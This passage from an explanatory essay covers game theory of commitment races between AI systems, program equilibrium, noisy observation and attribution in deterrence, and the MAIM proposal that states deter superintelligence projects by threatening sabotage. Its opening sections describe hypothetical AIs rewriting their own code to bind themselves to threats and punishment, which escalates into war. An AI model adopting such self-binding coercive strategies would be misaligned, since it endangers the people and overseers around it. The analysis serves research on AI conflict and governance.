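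In Kokotajlo's main example, neither side intends to extort anyone. Two advanced AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war because they define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

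Two standard definitions of a fair deal are the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose two agents have 100 tonnes of grain to divide and get nothing if they fight. The first can use all of it, but the second can use only 50 tonnes.

| Definition of fairness | First agent's share | Second agent's share |
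|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 |

If the first agent insists on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share and the second on its Nash share, they demand nearly 117 tonnes between them, and each sees the other as a bully. If they swapped definitions, they would leave a sixth of the grain unclaimed. Their demands conflict when each agent settles on the definition that happens to favour it, which is perhaps more likely than chance would suggest.

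Kokotajlo accepts that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, but sees several reasons why AI systems might be different. People can seldom bind themselves for life just by deciding to, whereas an AI might do so by changing its own code. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. The threat was harmless because she couldn't bind herself to carry it out. An AI might also be able to prove its commitment more easily, be harder to retaliate against, and have less reason to worry about its reputation. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on them.

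A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler example. Two AIs can each commit a successor to demanding 60% of something they both want, for instance by giving it binding instructions that the other AI can audit. The audit takes time, so both may commit before either sees what the other did.

If two AIs each commit at a random moment in the same ten days and an audit takes a day, there is a 19% chance that the second commits before an audit can reveal the first's commitment. Cutting the audit to a tenth of a day reduces this to about 2%. But each AI gains by moving earlier, so both would probably commit near the start of the ten days, and the real chance would be higher.

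An AI could demand 60% unless it found that the other had made an incompatible demand. The agenda points out that this might not help, because an opponent who knew about the exception would have a reason to demand more. Suppose each side can demand either 60% or 40%, and incompatible demands leave both with nothing. Demanding 60% gives a higher expected share as long as the chance that the other side also demands 60% is below one in three. If an opponent knows that the AI will back down, that chance is effectively zero, so the opponent does better by demanding 60%.

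### Programs that read each other

Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If one player is bound to copy the other's move and the other is bound to do the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both commitments. Harrenstein and colleagues avoid this by imposing an order on the commitments. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) avoids it by having each player submit a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing a move.

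Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier is played only once, and each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program has exactly the same text and defects otherwise. Both players get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the one who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Such a pair of programs is called a program equilibrium. It sustains cooperation without repeated play or an unusual theory of rational choice. DiGiovanni points out that a causal decision theorist would submit such a program too, because the other program will read it.

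Tennenholtz's programs compare text because no general method can establish whether two programs behave alike. As a result, renaming a variable is enough to turn cooperation into defection. More flexible programs try to prove that the other program will cooperate, but analysing an unfamiliar program is difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that the top finishers in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code, even though they could read it.

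A deeper problem is that there are too many equilibria. Tennenholtz proves that programs playing a game once can sustain the same wide range of outcomes that the folk theorem allows in repeated games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these include the earlier lopsided arrangement in which A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that any equilibrium in fixed moves is still an equilibrium when the players submit programs that always make those moves.

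Chicken shows how this can go wrong. With the payoffs in the earlier table, programs could have both drivers swerve, for 0 each, or have either driver go straight while the other swerves, for 5 and −1. Each program would go straight if the other's text differed from its own. The programs can read each other perfectly, but only after the drivers have chosen them. If each driver submits the program that favours them, the texts differ, so both go straight and both lose 100.

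DiGiovanni therefore distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can usually agree that mutual cooperation is an improvement, and conditional commitments let them reach it safely. In Chicken, they want different outcomes, and being better at making commitments doesn't help them choose between those outcomes.

### Would capable agents avoid the race?

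Fighting leaves both sides worse off than some deal would have, so it seems odd that very capable agents would ever fight. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, attributes to Yudkowsky the view that superintelligent AIs would surely be clever enough to coordinate. DiGiovanni replies that a gamble can be sensible beforehand even if it turns out badly, as with the AI that demands 60%. He doesn't expect such demands to be normal, because fewer opponents will accept them than will accept a fair division, but he thinks some agents may have values or beliefs that make the risk worth taking.

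A popular proposal is to demand a fair share and reject unfair offers more often the more unfair they are. Suppose an equal split is fair and your opponent demands 60%. If you accept with a probability just under five in six, your opponent gets slightly less than 50% on average and would have done better to ask for half. But this deters only an opponent that chooses its demand in response to your policy. If it has already committed to 60% without considering your policy, you face a roughly one in six chance of a fight. You are also refusing to adapt to your opponent's policy, so you can't be very confident that your opponent will adapt to yours.

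Yudkowsky has suggested a way to limit the damage when two agents disagree about fairness. Each makes a series of offers that are progressively worse for both sides, but worse for itself than for the other, until they reach one that both accept. An agent can't gain by adopting a more selfish idea of fairness, and any bargain they reach is still better than a fight. DiGiovanni objects that some agents might refuse to take part. An agent that expects its opponent to back down may worry that a safer procedure would encourage the opponent to ask for more. The opponent could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

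Agents that all reasoned in the same way might also coordinate without communicating, but DiGiovanni doubts that a shared decision theory would be enough. Two agents that follow functional decision theory could still notice different evidence, describe the problem differently or take different shortcuts, and so make different demands. There is also no single best way to bargain that all agents would eventually discover, because the best way depends on whom an agent expects to meet.

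Two agents that follow updateless decision theory can still make incompatible demands. An updateless agent seems to have no need to hurry, because it can think for as long as it likes and then do what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni grants that this could prevent careless commitments, such as those that overlook another definition of fairness. But if each agent refuses to let its knowledge of the other's demand affect its own, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. If two updateless drivers each start with a 3% prior that the other will go straight, below the earlier threshold of about 5%, they will crash however long they think.

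The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents face little time pressure to commit. An agent must commit before it looks at the other's commitment, but it can delay looking until it has thought carefully. Two careful agents should then make demands that nearly match, and they can arrange for a small overlap to do little damage.

In the essay's example, two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each has committed to destroy whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%. The losses grow quickly as the claims rise. If both claimed 60% under the same kind of rule, each would end up with 20%.

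Within days, the essay's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose an agent adds an exception and will yield to any opponent that committed without foreseeing that exception. This seems harmless, because the exception can't encourage an opponent that never considered it. But if many agents reason like this, an opponent that commits without thinking wins after all.

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in principle. He has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and thinks that he and others have got stuck at about the same place. The best available answer may be for everyone to race as cleverly as they can while trading and cooperating. He points out that people often give in to threats, so AI systems that learn from people or defer to them may not be much better at resisting them.

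None of this shows how common such conflicts would be. The incentive to race depends on how many opponents are likely to give in. DiGiovanni's arguments are stronger as a reply to people who are sure that capable agents will avoid the problem than as a forecast that they won't.

### Delaying commitments

Another approach gives agents time to discover a clash before their commitments become final. Under one proposed protocol, agents register commitments with a shared system that records their order of arrival. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and until then the agent can withdraw it. The agent that registered later may make its final decision depend on the earlier agent's, but not the other way round.

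Suppose two drivers throw out their steering wheels a second apart, before either can see what the other has done. The wheels come back a minute later, and each driver has one chance to catch their own. The driver who threw second can decide to catch her wheel only if the first driver doesn't catch his. He lets his go, so she catches hers and swerves, and they avoid the crash.

Both parties submit their final decisions sealed and reveal them after the deadline. Without this rule, each would rush to announce that she had decided not to withdraw, which would start another race. If either reveals her decision early, anyone who learns of it can cancel her commitment.

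The delay doesn't remove the advantage of registering first, so agents would still race to register. The later driver could also refuse to back down, hoping to frighten the earlier one or build a reputation for ruthlessness. The greatest difficulty is probably that agents could bind themselves outside the system. The system would work only if outside commitments were harder to make or less believable, and the agents best at making them would have the least reason to join.

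### Deciding what to learn

If learning about the other side can put an agent at a disadvantage, it has to decide what to find out as well as what to commit to. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) includes this decision for two AIs, Alice and Bob, that will eventually bargain through programs. Before each knows which program the other has chosen, it can bind itself to some restriction on its future program, open or close a channel that reports the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and improving its abilities.

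The restriction can be partial. Alice might hand the remaining decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory, without yet settling what it will demand. She might also close her channel if she wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she is bound to it. Bob has a reason to commit to a high demand in the meantime only if she will hear of it and adapt, so she closes the channel to try to show him that such a commitment would be pointless. But Bob may close his channel for the same reason, and then neither learns that their demands are incompatible.

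In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni explains why Bob might not want to check Alice's program before choosing his own, even though checking might seem to avoid the danger. Alice can write her program to demand more if Bob looked first, since an opponent who looks is probably planning to adapt. Suppose she will demand 70% if he looks, leaving him with 30%. If he doesn't look and demands 50%, he gets 50% when their demands are compatible and nothing when they clash. Not looking is then better for him as long as the chance of a clash is below 40%. Alice could also demand more from a program that promises to lower its demands after a clash.

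Game theorists usually predict that players will reach a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni doubts this assumption here, because an agent that learned enough about its opponent to respond optimally might have been better off not knowing. Past behaviour may also be a poor guide, since the agents' earlier dealings probably involved lower stakes and different opponents. He suggests asking instead what each agent would plausibly believe about the other and what it would do given those beliefs.

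The model leaves out bluffing, private information, third parties and reputation, and it assumes every commitment is fully credible. DiGiovanni doubts that adding imperfect credibility or private information would change which remedies look most promising. Reputation could matter more, because an agent that expects to bargain with many others has to consider how those others will respond to a damaging fight.

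## What if commitments or attackers cannot be observed?

Alice and Bob might choose not to look at each other's commitments, but more often an agent wants to look and can't see clearly. Its evidence of a rival's commitment may be a blurred satellite photograph, and its evidence of who attacked it may be a few lines of code that anyone could have copied.

### Commitments seen through noise

Suppose a defender decides whether to post a garrison on its border, and a neighbour then decides whether to advance. The defender's payoff comes first.

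| | Neighbour stays out | Neighbour advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Garrison** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **No garrison** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Posting a garrison lowers the defender's payoff by 1 whatever the neighbour does, and an advance lowers it by 2. The neighbour wants to advance only if the border is open. If the neighbour can see the border perfectly, the defender posts the garrison, the neighbour stays out, and the defender gets 5. If the neighbour cannot see the border, the defender posts no garrison. The neighbour expects this and advances, so the defender gets 4.

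Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second mover observes can destroy the whole advantage of moving first. Suppose the neighbour's scouts are right 90% of the time. If the neighbour is certain that the defender will post a garrison, it treats any report of an open border as a scout's mistake and stays out. The defender can then leave the border open and collect 6, so a certain garrison is not an equilibrium. If the neighbour is certain that the border is open, it ignores reports of a garrison and advances anyway, so posting one would achieve nothing. The only equilibrium in which neither side randomises is an open border and an advance. The same argument holds if the scouts are right 99.9% of the time.

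Bagwell's argument depends on the neighbour being certain of what the defender will do. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that, with little noise, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which the players randomise and the outcome is close to that under perfect observation. Because the defender occasionally leaves the border open, the neighbour has a reason to listen to its scouts. If the scouts are right 90% of the time, the defender posts the garrison 90% of the time. A report of an open border is then as likely to be wrong as right, and the neighbour stays out after 37.5% of such reports. It always stays out after a report of a garrison. The defender's average payoff is 4.875, or 4.99 if the scouts are right 99% of the time. In this game, the equilibrium disappears only when the scouts are wrong more than a quarter of the time.

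Real doubt about the defender can have the same effect without any randomising. Suppose 20% of defenders can't afford a garrison. Even if all the others post one, a report of an open border is right 69% of the time, so the neighbour acts on it. A defender that can afford a garrison then gets an average payoff of 4.8 with one and 4.2 without. Bagwell's result therefore needs a neighbour that knows the defender's situation perfectly but sees the border poorly, which seems unusual. But in Adolph and Wolfstetter's chain-store model, occasional misreadings undid deterrence even though newcomers were unsure which kind of store they faced.

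*Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory test of a similar game with four levels of signal quality. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell's result predicts, so in practice imperfect observation probably weakens a commitment without making it worthless.

An agent can also learn of another's commitment by predicting it, which may favour the worse predictor. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of an AI system that can predict people perfectly but is opaque to them. A person who binds herself can be sure the system knows, but she can't verify the system's commitments. Both sides also gain by appearing more resolute than they are, so neither should give much weight to a commitment the other merely announces.

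### Attackers who can hide

A victim can't punish an attacker it can't identify, so if it identifies the culprit only half the time, the expected punishment falls by half. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that deterrence can weaken by much more than this, because each attacker's chance of escaping blame depends on what the others do.

In their model, at most one of several potential attackers gets a chance to attack, and the defender sees evidence that may mislead it. The defender may miss an attack, as Iran did when it blamed faulty parts for centrifuges that the Stuxnet computer worm was breaking. It may blame the wrong party. In 1998 American investigators initially attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, and a strike team went to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. It may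 also see an attack where there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, but it was a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch.

The defender gains by punishing the culprit but loses by punishing anyone else, so it retaliates only if it is sure enough, say 75%. Suppose country B's attacks leave B's usual traces 90% of the time, and country A's attacks leave similar traces 20% of the time. If the two countries attack equally often, there is an 82% chance that B is guilty when these traces appear, and the defender retaliates. If A starts attacking twice as often, the chance falls to 69%, and the defender holds back. B can now attack more freely. Baliga and colleagues prove that in their model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, every other attacker attacks at least as often as before.

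Attackers can also exploit this. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. The model predicts that attackers will prefer to imitate states that are already aggressive and easy to identify, because a defender will readily believe they are guilty. It also implies that a defender can't safely ignore its quieter adversaries, because they could attack without being punished if it blamed every attack on the most aggressive one.

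### When better attribution backfires

Better evidence can make attacks more common. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, North Korea gains 1/3 from attacking the United States and loses 1 if the United States retaliates. The United States retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that an attack took place. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, which American investigators can find in a quarter of attacks.

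| | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the code identifies for certain | 0% | 25% |
| Attacks that set off an ordinary alarm | 75% | 50% |
| Quiet periods that set off an ordinary alarm | 25% | 25% |
| Ordinary alarms followed by retaliation | 67% | 33% |
| How often North Korea attacks | 25% | 33% |

After the discovery, an alarm without the code is more likely to be false. If North Korea still attacked 25% of the time, only 40% of these alarms would be real, and the United States would ignore them. Punishing only the attacks that the code confirms wouldn't deter North Korea, because a 25% chance of losing 1 is an expected loss of 1/4, which is less than the gain of 1/3. North Korea therefore attacks more often, until half of the alarms without the code are real again.

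Detecting more attacks can also backfire if the newly detected ones are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues imagine that Iran starts to detect Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi attacks. Iran therefore stops trusting signs of a Saudi attack, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes signs of an Israeli attack less reliable too. In their numerical example, Israel goes from attacking at 80% of its opportunities to attacking at all of them, Saudi Arabia goes from 50% to 100%, and Iran never retaliates.

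In Baliga and colleagues' model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender can tell who carried them out. Missing an attack is better for deterrence than detecting it and suspecting the wrong state. Baliga and colleagues chose their numbers to show that attribution can backfire and don't estimate how often it does.

### What the defender should commit to

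After an attack, the defender has no reason to consider the attacks that a tougher policy would have prevented. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender that can commit in advance should therefore commit to retaliating more than it will later want to, and that each attacker then attacks either less or the same amount.

But it shouldn't retaliate more after every alarm. In another of their examples, an ambiguous alarm goes off a third of the time whether or not there has been an attack. A clear alarm follows half of all attacks and a sixth of quiet periods. A defender that can't commit retaliates half the time after either alarm, and the attacker takes every opportunity. The best commitment is to ignore ambiguous alarms and retaliate after three-quarters of clear ones. Punishing an ambiguous alarm deters nobody, because the attacker is just as likely to face it if it stays quiet. With the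 commitment, attacking raises the chance of retaliation by

3/4 × (1/2 − 1/6) = 1/4,

which is just enough to deter an attacker who would gain 1/4. The attacker's gain is that low half the time, so it now takes only half its opportunities. (The paper gives a quarter, which seems to include the periods when no opportunity arises.)

The defender should also concentrate on the adversaries it can most easily deter, who aren't necessarily the most aggressive. Threats are wasted on a state that will attack whatever happens, but a small increase in the risk of retaliation may deter one that is nearly indifferent. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga and colleagues recommend hitting back hard when the evidence is good and accepting that some attacks will go unpunished. Holding governments responsible for every attack from their territory would invite others to attack from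 there.

Having a milder response available can weaken deterrence. A defender that is unsure of the culprit will be tempted to use the milder weapon because a mistake would do less harm, so attackers have less to fear. The defender might do better to rule out that weapon in advance. In the model, having a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but the model leaves out some of the dangers of using one, such as making nuclear first use seem normal. It also assumes that the defender wants to punish a culprit it has identified, so it does not address whether retaliation is credible at all.

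### Capabilities that are lost when shown

A target also has to believe that the threatener can carry out its threat, but revealing some capabilities destroys them. For example, a zero-day exploit gets into a computer system through a flaw that its owner doesn't know about. If a state describes the flaw, the target will believe the threat but can repair the flaw. The target can't tell whether the state is bluffing if it says only that it has such a weapon. By contrast, the Soviets in *Dr. Strangelove* could have announced their doomsday machine without disabling it.

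If only one in ten states that claim to have such a weapon has one, the claim won't deter a target whose threshold, like the bank teller's, is one in five. A state with several exploits could use one on a minor target to show that it can find them, and keep the rest secret. But it would lose that exploit, and its rivals would search their systems more carefully. Slides on Baliga and colleagues' model, published by the research company NSI (2019), list the effect of single-use weapons as an open question.

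A state that expects to fight has more reason to keep its exploits secret, while one that wants to prevent a war has more reason to reveal them. This makes silence hard to interpret, because a silent state may have no exploits or may be saving them for a surprise attack.

Inspections raise a similar difficulty. To prove that a laboratory isn't building something dangerous, its owner may have to let inspectors see designs they could copy and weak points they could attack. A state might therefore refuse inspection even when it is complying with an agreement.

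### Threatening to sabotage superintelligence

A proposal about AI depends on all these kinds of observation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would try to sabotage a rival's project if it came close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They would do so because a state that alone had superintelligence might be able to dominate the others and perhaps even disable their nuclear weapons. The prospect of sabotage would then deter states from trying to build it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

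The sabotage could range from covert interference and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think states will probably behave this way by default. Their suggestions for making the situation more stable include agreeing on steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals verify what the data centres are doing.

MAIM threatens to make a project fail, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes critics at the research institute RAND who object that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged. The state may therefore think it has little to lose by trying. If a project costs 10 and success is worth 100, the threat deters only if sabotage would work more than 90% of the time. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis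 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that sabotage could be that reliable. Developers could restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy, and Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project. If protection cost another 20, sabotage would need to work only 70% of the time to deter the state. But protection would also make sabotage less likely to work.

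#### Can rivals see progress?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable guides to a rival's progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less infrastructure than American models. Conversely, a state that stockpiles chips may only be planning a national cloud-computing service. Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and that at least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers would recognise the approach of superintelligence in time.

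Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that security at most laboratories is lax. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from Abecassis's institute, agrees that visibility is probably high as long as training an advanced model takes many thousands of specialised chips, but warns that this could change.

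MAIM also makes strong security a problem. According to the agenda, laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but not so secure that rival governments couldn't observe their work. Arnold notes that a spy who can measure a project's progress may also be able to steal its secrets and catch up. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, accepts that supporters of MAIM have a reason not to want the strongest security at AI laboratories.

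Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could eventually check a site without leaking its secrets, but Arnold objects that the tools for this don't yet exist. Abecassis finds the plan for obtaining inspections circular. States are supposed to win access by threatening sabotage if a rival crosses a line, but without inspections they can't tell whether the rival has crossed it. They could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which he describes as a sort of blackmail that states would have reason to resist.

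Even good monitoring may not prevent all cheating. If a state were certain that its rival had been deterred, it would dismiss signs of a secret project as false alarms, just as the neighbour dismissed reports of an open border. The rival could then start such a project. States might avoid this by binding themselves to respond to clear evidence, but they would first have to agree on what counts as clear.

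#### Where is the line?

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis thinks this is dangerously late, because there might be little time between crossing the line and gaining a decisive advantage. A state could also approach the line gradually, handing a little more research to AI each month so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. An earlier line based on particular abilities would be hard to draw, since a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too, and even its developers can't predict exactly what it will be able to do. Abecassis would prefer limits on chip production or large data centres, which would be easier to monitor but would delay some of AI's benefits.

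Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Minor sabotage could also warn a rival that it was going too far. The comparison with cyberattacks is limited, however, because a state can easily avoid attacking a power grid but may come close to automated research just by improving its commercial products.

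#### Would states strike early?

Poor visibility could also lead states to attack projects that pose no threat. Suppose a strike does 20 units of harm to the state that launches it, while failing to stop a rival that is close to superintelligence does it 100. The state should strike whenever it thinks the chance that the rival is that close is above 20%. Say the true chance is 5%, and the state's spies raise the alarm in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance of danger is 32%, so the state strikes, and about two in three strikes hit a harmless project. If better inspections cut false alarms to 1% of harmless cases, fewer than one in five strikes would hit a harmless project.

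Arnold also fears a spiral like the one in the first-strike game, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could cause early or mistaken attacks. But they say the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would reduce it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks states would be safe if they rejected MAIM. It also means much of the proposal's value depends on transparency that rivals haven't yet agreed to.

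In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list difficult attribution as one of the ways MAIM falls short of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage deters a developer whether or not it could identify the saboteur. That seems right, but the developer will also want to deter sabotage, and Baliga and colleagues' model suggests this could be difficult. If the United States expected sabotage from China, Russia could attack and expect China to be blamed. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. The United States might also mistake an ordinary technical failure for sabotage and retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

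#### The debate since

Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months, assuming the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. These are personal estimates, and he adds that any such standoff would last only if each side could verify what the other was doing.

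*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes extending MAIM to many countries, alongside an international organisation that would control computing resources. That might make the threat harder for any one state to escape, but having more possible saboteurs would also make it harder to identify an attacker.

In his 2026 commentary *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares the US-China AI race to the game of Chicken and calls for both countries to slow down and verify each other's compliance. He doesn't discuss MAIM, but he writes that AI agents are already building the next generation of models, which is close to the line Hendrycks suggested. He describes both countries as still racing ahead, so the prospect of sabotage doesn't yet seem to be restraining either.

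## What if the adversary wants different things?

An adversary can understand and believe a threat but still mind it less than the threatener assumed. In the deterrence condition *p* × *H* > *G*, both the harm *H* and the gain *G* depend on the adversary's values, which the threatener usually has to guess. Suppose an ordinary adversary would gain 20 by acting and lose 100 if punished. It holds back if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 20%. The table changes one of this adversary's values at a time.

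| Adversary | Gain from acting | Harm from punishment | Chance of punishment that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 100 | Over 20% |
| Barely minds the punishment | 20 | 15 | Not even certainty |
| Will lose 60 if it does nothing | 80 | 100 | Over 80% |
| Gains 120 when its enemy hits back | 20 | −20 | None |

The second row would describe robbers who didn't care about a bard's blood, had the bards of Gujarat met any. The last row could describe a rebel group that expects reprisals to bring it recruits, so a more credible threat of reprisals makes it keener to act.

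A policy of refusing to pay can also fail against a threatener who values the harm itself, because the policy works by leaving threateners with nothing except the cost of carrying out their threats. In the earlier ransom example, with a demand of 30 and a cost of 10, threats stopped being profitable once three-quarters of targets refused. A threatener who enjoys the harm and values it at 15 still gains 5 from each threat if everybody refuses. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* suggests that sadists, who enjoy others' suffering, and fanatics, who may think it morally good to make wrongdoers suffer, might be like this. A target might still buy such a person off, but probably only in instalments, as with the blackmailer who could sell a secret.

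### When doing nothing seems worse

In July and August 1941 the United States and other Western powers froze Japan's assets and then cut off its oil, hoping to moderate its policies. Japan's leaders knew the United States had greater naval power and a far stronger economy. But they feared that without oil they would have to give up their war in China and would end up at their enemies' mercy. They also thought diplomacy would fail and the military balance would never again be so favourable. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor, hoping a heavy blow would persuade the Americans to withdraw from the western Pacific, but the attack enraged the American public.

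The embargo may have made American resolve more believable, but it also made waiting worse for Japan. Suppose Japan expected to lose 40 by doing nothing and put the chance of retaliation at 70%. With the other numbers as before, attacking would gain it 60 against an expected punishment of 70, so it would wait. If the embargo raised the chance of retaliation to 100% and the loss from waiting to 90, attacking would gain it 110 against a punishment of 100, so it would attack.

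Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973 is harder to explain by doubts about Israel's resolve. Israel had held the Sinai peninsula since 1967. Egypt's leaders considered their forces inferior and correctly expected a major Israeli response and heavy casualties. But they faced a growing crisis at home and feared that better relations between the superpowers would soon make war impossible. President Sadat also thought Israel would only get stronger. He replaced his commanders until he found some who believed they could work around Israel's advantages in aircraft and tanks. They planned a limited attack and hoped other countries would impose a ceasefire before Israel could reverse their gains.

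Egypt had made a plainer mistake in 1969, when it started a war of attrition along the Suez Canal without expecting Israel to bomb deep inside Egypt. A better understanding of Israel's likely response might have prevented that war. In 1973 Egypt's leaders understood that Israel would fight, but they were too optimistic that it would accept losing its positions on the canal. They eventually recovered the Sinai under a peace treaty, so their gamble looks less foolish than Japan's.

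The obvious remedy is to make waiting less painful. In the table, cutting the loss from inaction from 60 to 20 lowers the chance of punishment needed to deter an attack from 80% to 40%. Cutting that loss may be easier than making the deterrent threat twice as credible. But a merely ambitious state can claim to be desperate, and relieving it would then reward its threat to attack. It is also a little too easy to explain any attack afterwards by saying that the attacker must have found peace intolerable. There is evidence of what the leaders of Japan and Egypt thought at the time, but a deterrer seldom has such evidence before an attack.

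### How often do threats between states work?

Political scientists have disagreed sharply about how common such failures are. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 58 crises, dating back to the nineteenth century, in which one state threatened another and a third threatened to defend the victim. They counted 34 successes, or 59%. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, reviewed earlier versions of the list and rejected most of the cases, accepting only ten as genuine attempts at deterrence, of which at most two succeeded.

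Both sides defined success in much the same way but disagreed about how to tell whether a challenger had meant to attack. This matters because a threat can't deter an attack that nobody was planning. Huth and Russett relied on what states did and said publicly, while Lebow and Stein wanted historical evidence of intentions. For example, Lebow and Stein found no evidence that the Soviet Union was planning to attack Turkey after the Second World War. In *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990), Huth and Russett replied that they had used British intelligence reports of Soviet troop movements in March 1946, which were consistent with a possible attack.

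Lebow and Stein explained the failures by arguing that leaders who feel they have to challenge a rival tend to convince themselves it will work and ignore warnings that it won't. Huth and Russett accepted that looking only at serious challengers made sense for studying this self-deception, but thought it a poor way to find out when deterrence succeeds. They also cited experiments in which people took greater risks to avoid losses than to make gains. That would help explain Japan and Egypt without assuming that their leaders deceived themselves.

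Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, notes that several scholars, including Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, had warned against judging deterrence from a sample of its failures. If a state deters 95 of 100 possible attackers, historians have five wars to study and little record of the other cases. Fearon thinks the problem is more serious than that, because states choose whether to start a crisis. If a defender's commitment looks firm beforehand, opportunists stay away and mostly determined challengers remain. The defender's threats during the crisis are then more credible than usual but also more likely to fail.

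Suppose a defender has 100 rivals, most of them opportunists.

| | Commitment looks doubtful beforehand | Commitment looks firm beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals that never start a crisis | 0 | 75 |
| Rivals that start one and then back down | 60 | 5 |
| Rivals that attack | 40 | 20 |
| Success rate of threats made during a crisis | 60% | 20% |

The firm commitment halves the number of attacks, but someone who studied only the crises would think it worked a third as well. Lebow and Stein kept mainly the cases with credible threats, so they may have selected the crises in which deterrence was most likely to fail. If so, their low success rate is what we would expect from rational states, and it is weak evidence of how often deterrence prevents crises from starting.

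Fearon supports this with two crises involving Germany. In 1903 Germany sent gunships to make Venezuela pay its debts, expecting no resistance from the United States. President Theodore Roosevelt concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean and hinted at force, and Germany accepted arbitration, although it was far from clear that Roosevelt would have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, backed Austria against Serbia even though he apparently thought Russia was as likely to fight as not. When Russia mobilised, German leaders believed it would fight, and went to war anyway. Both crises fit the argument well, but two cases can't establish a general pattern.

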